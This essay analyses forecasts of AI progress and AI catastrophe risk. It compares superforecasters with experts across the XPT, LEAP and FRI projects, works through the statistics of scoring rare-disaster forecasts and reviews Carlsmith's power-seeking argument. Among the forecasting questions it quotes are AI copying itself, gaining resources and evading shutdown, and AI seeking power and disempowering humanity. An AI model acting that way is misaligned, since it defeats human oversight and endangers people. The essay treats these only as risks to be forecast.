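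Revenue is the best evidence that AI has become useful faster than expected, since customers are unlikely to pay tens of billions of dollars for AI that only does well on benchmarks. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. But revenue doesn't measure how much AI changes the economy. Their combined revenue is about 0.3% of US annual output, so the companies could grow enormously before the effect was clear in national statistics.

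LEAP forecasters also underestimated how much work generative AI would assist with, but they overestimated how fast that share would grow. According to Todd, most expected it to reach about 4% by the end of 2025, and it reached 5.7%. Comparing only those two figures is misleading because FRI had told respondents that the 2024 share was 2%. Researchers later revised their estimates, and the midpoint for November 2024 became 4.1%. Forecasters had expected the share to double, but on the revised figures it grew by only about 40%.

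Forecasts of little change in growth and employment by 2026 were correct, but they were easy to make. People who expect AI to transform the economy in the 2030s would have predicted a fairly normal 2026, as would people who expect it never to do so. The result is evidence against forecasts of an immediate upheaval. It is much weaker evidence for the median superforecaster's prediction of 2.5% annual growth by 2030, and almost no evidence for the same prediction for 2050.

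### Have superforecasters improved since 2022?

Superforecasters have largely stopped expecting slower progress than experts. In the XPT, they expected an AI to win Olympiad gold five years later than experts did. In LEAP's first three rounds, in 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Between 2025 and 2026, superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society more than experts did.

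There is less evidence that superforecasters have become more accurate. In the virology study, they expected a result to take more than five years, and it arrived within months. Their 2026 forecast for METR's benchmark looked too low before the survey closed. Their prediction of when AI would match them at forecasting was closer than the experts', but still later than the trend suggested.

The errors are hard to compare over time because the participants, questions, deadlines and pace of AI progress have all changed. An eight-month forecast has less room for error than a three-year one. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster improvement of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, but his forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued.

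Some superforecasters have changed their minds about how well AI can forecast. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with top human forecasters on social and political questions. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says this was probably true then but that AI is now close to human performance. He argues this partly on the grounds that models that solve open problems in mathematics must be able to produce new ideas. His work with Preseen gives him a close view of these systems and a stake in their success.

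The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would be a worse miss than the one on the Olympiad question. Both forecasts are consistent with a "no", so that result would be little evidence of which group was right.

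## What a short track record can show about rare disasters

A forecaster's good record on short-term questions is only weak evidence that their 0.3% estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe is more accurate than another forecaster's 3%. Few short-term questions test probabilities that small, and if no catastrophe happens, both forecasters will have expected that.

### When nothing happens

Suppose that one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.3% chance by some date and another gives it 3%. The outcome changes the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to it. If no catastrophe comes, the ratio is

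0.997 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

Suppose one forecast gives a catastrophe a 3% chance and another gives it 0.3%. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the evidence favours the lower forecast by only 1.03 to 1. A reader who had trusted both equally should raise her confidence in the lower forecast from 50% to 50.7%. If the catastrophe does happen, the evidence favours the higher forecast by 10 to 1.

Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower forecaster would require n independent questions of this kind, with no disaster on any of them, where

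n = ln 20 / ln(0.997 / 0.97) ≈ 109

Even that is optimistic, because if 0.3% is the correct probability for each of the 109 disasters, there is still a 28% chance that at least one happens. A single disaster would cut the odds from 20 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, and AI experts gave a 0.35% chance. If 2030 passes without one, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by 1.003 to 1. Even reaching 2100 without one would favour them by only 1.11 to 1, because the experts gave that outcome an 88% chance.

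A forecaster can also consistently overestimate rare risks and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) show this with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a trillion questions for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

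If ε is the lowest forecast the cautious person will give, only a share ε of the questions are affected, with an average loss of about ε² on each. Averaged over all questions, the loss is about ε³. Luck makes scores vary far more than that, so the number of questions needed to detect the loss grows with 1/(ε³)², or 1/ε⁶, which is 10¹² when ε is 0.01.

The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, a similar calculation gives about 80,000 questions. Only around 800 of those would concern events with a chance below 1%, and a test could use just those. The habit is therefore harder to detect than most bad habits, but it can be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor conclude. The test would still have to use events that happen fairly often somewhere, such as bank failures,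 and someone who is accurate about banks may not be accurate about AI.

### Accuracy and worry in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute checked this more directly using the XPT. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, then compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, and none were statistically significant.

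Accuracy and views on risk may still be related. Luck strongly affects a ranking based on 38 questions, which weakens any observed correlation between the ranking and views on risk. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry about risk were 0.3, and only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill. The expected correlation would then be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 participants, that is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, so the study would miss it roughly half the time.

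The XPT has not found that accurate forecasters tend to give low estimates, which people assume when they cite superforecasters' records as a reason to believe their low estimates. It also has not found support for preferring the experts' higher estimates on the grounds that the experts did better at forecasting AI benchmarks.

### Should such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They ask how a forecaster could justify such a number to a skeptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Physics also helps them work out how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

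Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither kind of support. People have suggested animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparable cases, but these reveal little about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. No theory predicts how technology and governments will develop, either. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the XPT's participants explained their forecasts with much the same speculation as anyone else. The AI expert at the 75th percentile put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12%, at least a hundred times the estimate of the superforecaster at the 25th percentile.

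Skeptics suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of who makes them. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Skeptics also argue that scoring rules encourage high answers. Under the logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, someone who gives an event a 0% chance can never recover if it happens, so an unsure forecaster will choose a number near the top of her range.

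The argument about scoring is weaker than the others. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, she should act on the average, about 1%, so a scoring rule that leads her to report 1% hasn't biased her.

Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument applies whether the forecasts are too high or too low. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecast of 1% is a weak reason by itself. When billions of lives are at stake, a cost-benefit calculation can favor stopping AI development even if the 1% estimate is unsupported. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check.

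Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026, saying the estimates were no more rigorous than before and still did not come from "a validated model or method". They do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises FRI on LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

They are right that nobody has validated these numbers, but that is a reason to doubt low estimates as much as high ones. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and no validated method supports that forecast either.

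A government's decisions can imply a probability for a disaster even if it refuses to state one. Suppose a $1 billion programme would halve the risk of a disaster that would do $100 trillion in damage. A government that cares only about expected costs and turns the programme down is acting as if the disaster's probability were below 0.002%, since 0.00002 × 0.5 × $100 trillion = $1 billion. Similarly, Karger said in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published that congressional hearings on AI already rest on the assumption that the risk is large enough to matter, but people rarely say how large they think it is. Published estimates let others say whether they are more or less worried, and why.

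Karger compared this to the surveys of inflation expectations that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is a better reason to publish the numbers than to trust them, because every inflation forecast can eventually be checked against the actual rate, and forecasts of rare disasters can't be checked in the same way. He agreed that policymakers would find it hard to rely on an unexplained number from strangers recruited online.

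### Can smaller disasters help?

Another option is to score forecasts of smaller harms. Tim Harford wrote in the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that setting a deadline and waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast of human extinction. He saw an advantage in AIRO's questions about smaller losses of money or life, because people can observe those losses and might learn something from them about larger risks.

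Questions about more likely events are more informative. LEAP's superforecasters gave a major AI harm event roughly a 17.5% chance by 2031, while Metaculus users' forecasts implied at least 40%. If no such event happens, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by at least about 1.4 to 1 (0.825 / 0.60). If one does, it will favour Metaculus by at least about 2.3 to 1. Ten independent questions like this without a disaster would produce odds of 20 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour, whereas the catastrophe forecasts would require 109 questions.

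A forecaster who is right about accidents that kill 100 people could still be wrong about one that kills 800 million. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a reliable trend, and that any trend would describe today's AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

The odds of a catastrophe also depend heavily on how quickly disasters become rarer as death tolls rise. Suppose the number of disasters with at least x deaths is proportional to 1/x^a, a pattern that researchers often use for wars and terrorist attacks. A catastrophe is 8 million times as deadly as an accident that kills 100. If a is 1, there would be one catastrophe for every 8 million accidents that kill at least 100 people. If a is 0.5, there would be one for every 2,800. A few years of data on small accidents could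 not distinguish these possibilities well enough to be useful.

### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions, rewards careful forecasts when no outcome is available. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams and paying each person according to how closely she predicts the other team's median. If she expects the other team to look for the truth, her best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, one that people settle on when they need to agree but can't communicate.

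But people can also agree on less careful answers. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if all three give the same number. They could all win by saying zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the serious work, they have to do it too in order to win.

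Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for coming closest to the actual outcomes, another for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The first two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the lottery group's. On a measure that also covered the ranges people gave, the group scored against the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored against outcomes.

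This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing to match the actual outcomes, so the people predicting their answers had good reason to expect accurate ones. On an AI catastrophe question, neither the panel nor the people predicting its answers would have that incentive to match the actual outcome.

Shared or predictable biases are a more serious weakness. In the paper's mathematical model, a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize, and reports

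f = (αt + πm) / (α + π)

Here t is her own estimate, m is the average she expects from the others, and α and π are the weights she puts on truth and on the prize. The model assumes that everyone has unbiased information, so t and m are the same. But if she believes the risk is 5%, expects others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will report 2%.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem, as well as laziness, cheating and the temptation to ignore facts that the other team may not know. Large teams are more likely to find obscure facts, but their size doesn't correct a mistake that all their members share. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰).

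Narayanan and Kapoor add that future participants can now easily copy the XPT's published medians. Estimates could then converge without anyone learning anything about AI. The XPT reduced the pressure to conform by asking separately for people's own forecasts, though it did not reward those forecasts.

### Looking for early signs

FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration instead asked people who disagreed about AI risk to look for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The project recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people who were concerned, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI-caused extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded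 the project, recommended some of them.

The project lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent and tried to summarise the opponent's views. By the end, both sides could describe the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain much of the disagreement.

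The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4, not to the debate. The sceptics' highest final estimate was 2%, below the concerned group's lowest of 2.4%.

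The difficulty of killing the last survivors was only part of the reason for the low figures. The sceptics gave a 1% chance to an event in which AI killed more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the concerned group gave it 32%.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's minds. Participants forecast 33 of them in about ten minutes each and a few others in about an hour. They estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the existential risk if it happened, and the researchers calculated what they should think if it did not. These are some of the medians:

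| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two incidents | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% | 5% | 17% / 23.4% |
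| Superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction reaches 5% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

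The answer to the METR question would narrow the gap between the two sides more than the answer to any other question, but only by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair of opponents. A "yes" would raise the sceptics' median tenfold, but they gave it only a 1% chance.

The sceptics could not have expected a large change in their estimate, whichever question was asked. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If she now says 0.1%, there is at most a 10% chance that she will later say 1% or more, because a 10% chance of saying 1% already contributes 0.1% to that average. The small expected change therefore does not mean that the sceptics would ignore surprising evidence.

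Each side expected to learn most from people like themselves. Sceptics would become much more worried if superforecasters did, but would not react at all if the AI safety researchers became less worried. This is reasonable if their peers would change their minds only after learning something important, but what that would be remains unclear.

The individual figures are unstable. When the concerned group spent an hour on the question about deadly AI incidents, their median estimate of existential risk if such incidents happened was 17%, compared with 37% in a ten-minute version. Participants apparently found it hard to decide whether the incidents would mainly show that AI was dangerous or frighten governments into action.

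*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), another FRI project, developed 75 questions from interviews with 24 people, most of them AI experts, and asked eight skilled forecasters how much the answers would change their views on AI-caused extinction. On average, the project's questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites. The most informative one asked whether AI systems would do something like freeze many people's assets or stop them from voting. Its answer would still give the forecasters less than 4% of the information they would get from knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction.

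The two sides in the adversarial collaboration agreed more about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in almost all economically important fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

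### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

A separate project by Good Judgment found that superforecasters could accept much of the argument for AI risk and still reject its conclusion. They reviewed the report by Joe Carlsmith that Samotsvety's members had read, which divides the argument into six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compares their medians from May 2023 with his own estimates:

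| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| It seeks power and does over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| It permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
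| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six together | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying the probabilities of these premises gives 42% for them and 21% for him. They differed most on whether AI that did serious damage would go on to take control, which the superforecasters put at 5% and Carlsmith at 40%. If the superforecasters had used his estimate for that premise, the product of their six probabilities would have been eight times as high.

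Carlsmith's 5% is the product of his six estimates. The superforecasters' medians multiply to only about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall figure. This is another case where a group's medians don't combine to match its overall estimate.

Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' views. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, their records on long-range questions were less well established, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also considered the last premise partly a question of ethics, on which skilled forecasters had no special authority.

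Carlsmith accepted that the superforecasters' lower numbers should make him somewhat less confident, since higher ones would have made him more confident. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't determine how much less confident he should be. Someone with no view of the arguments has more reason to defer to the superforecasters than Carlsmith, who had spent years on those arguments. But he was also defending his own report, so his low opinion of the superforecasters' objections is weak evidence that the objections were bad.

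### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

Superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. How much that error should raise their estimates of the danger depends on how much higher those estimates are when progress is rapid. If the risk is R with rapid progress and S without it, raising the probability of rapid progress by d raises the overall risk by d × (R − S). LEAP's median risk estimates for 2050 were 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. Using those figures, raising the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise the overall risk from 1.8% to 3.4%.

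The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had a much smaller difference between R and S. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and said that such a success would raise their estimate of existential risk only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group expected it to make them slightly less worried. AI has since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, which should hardly have changed either group's estimate, judging by their earlier answers. But the forecasters answered in about ten minutes, and may have imagined something less impressive than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

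Other kinds of progress could matter more. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, was among the most informative in McCaslin and colleagues' study. In FRI's biosecurity survey, experts thought the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic would be five times as high if AI matched top virologists on a test. AI did so years earlier than they expected, so in underestimating progress they probably underestimated the risk too.

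The best reason to revise the sceptics' estimates is that the danger could come sooner than they expected. They gave AI a 30% chance of doing terrible harm within a thousand years but placed most of that risk after 2100. If progress brought a tenth of it forward to this century, it would add three percentage points. Some of that added risk would be of harm short of an existential catastrophe, but even a small part of it could exceed their 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100.

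A forecaster who said 0.1% because she thought dangerous AI was centuries away should therefore raise her estimate. Someone who gave the same number because she expected governments to contain dangerous AI has less reason to raise hers, unless faster progress has left governments too little time to respond.
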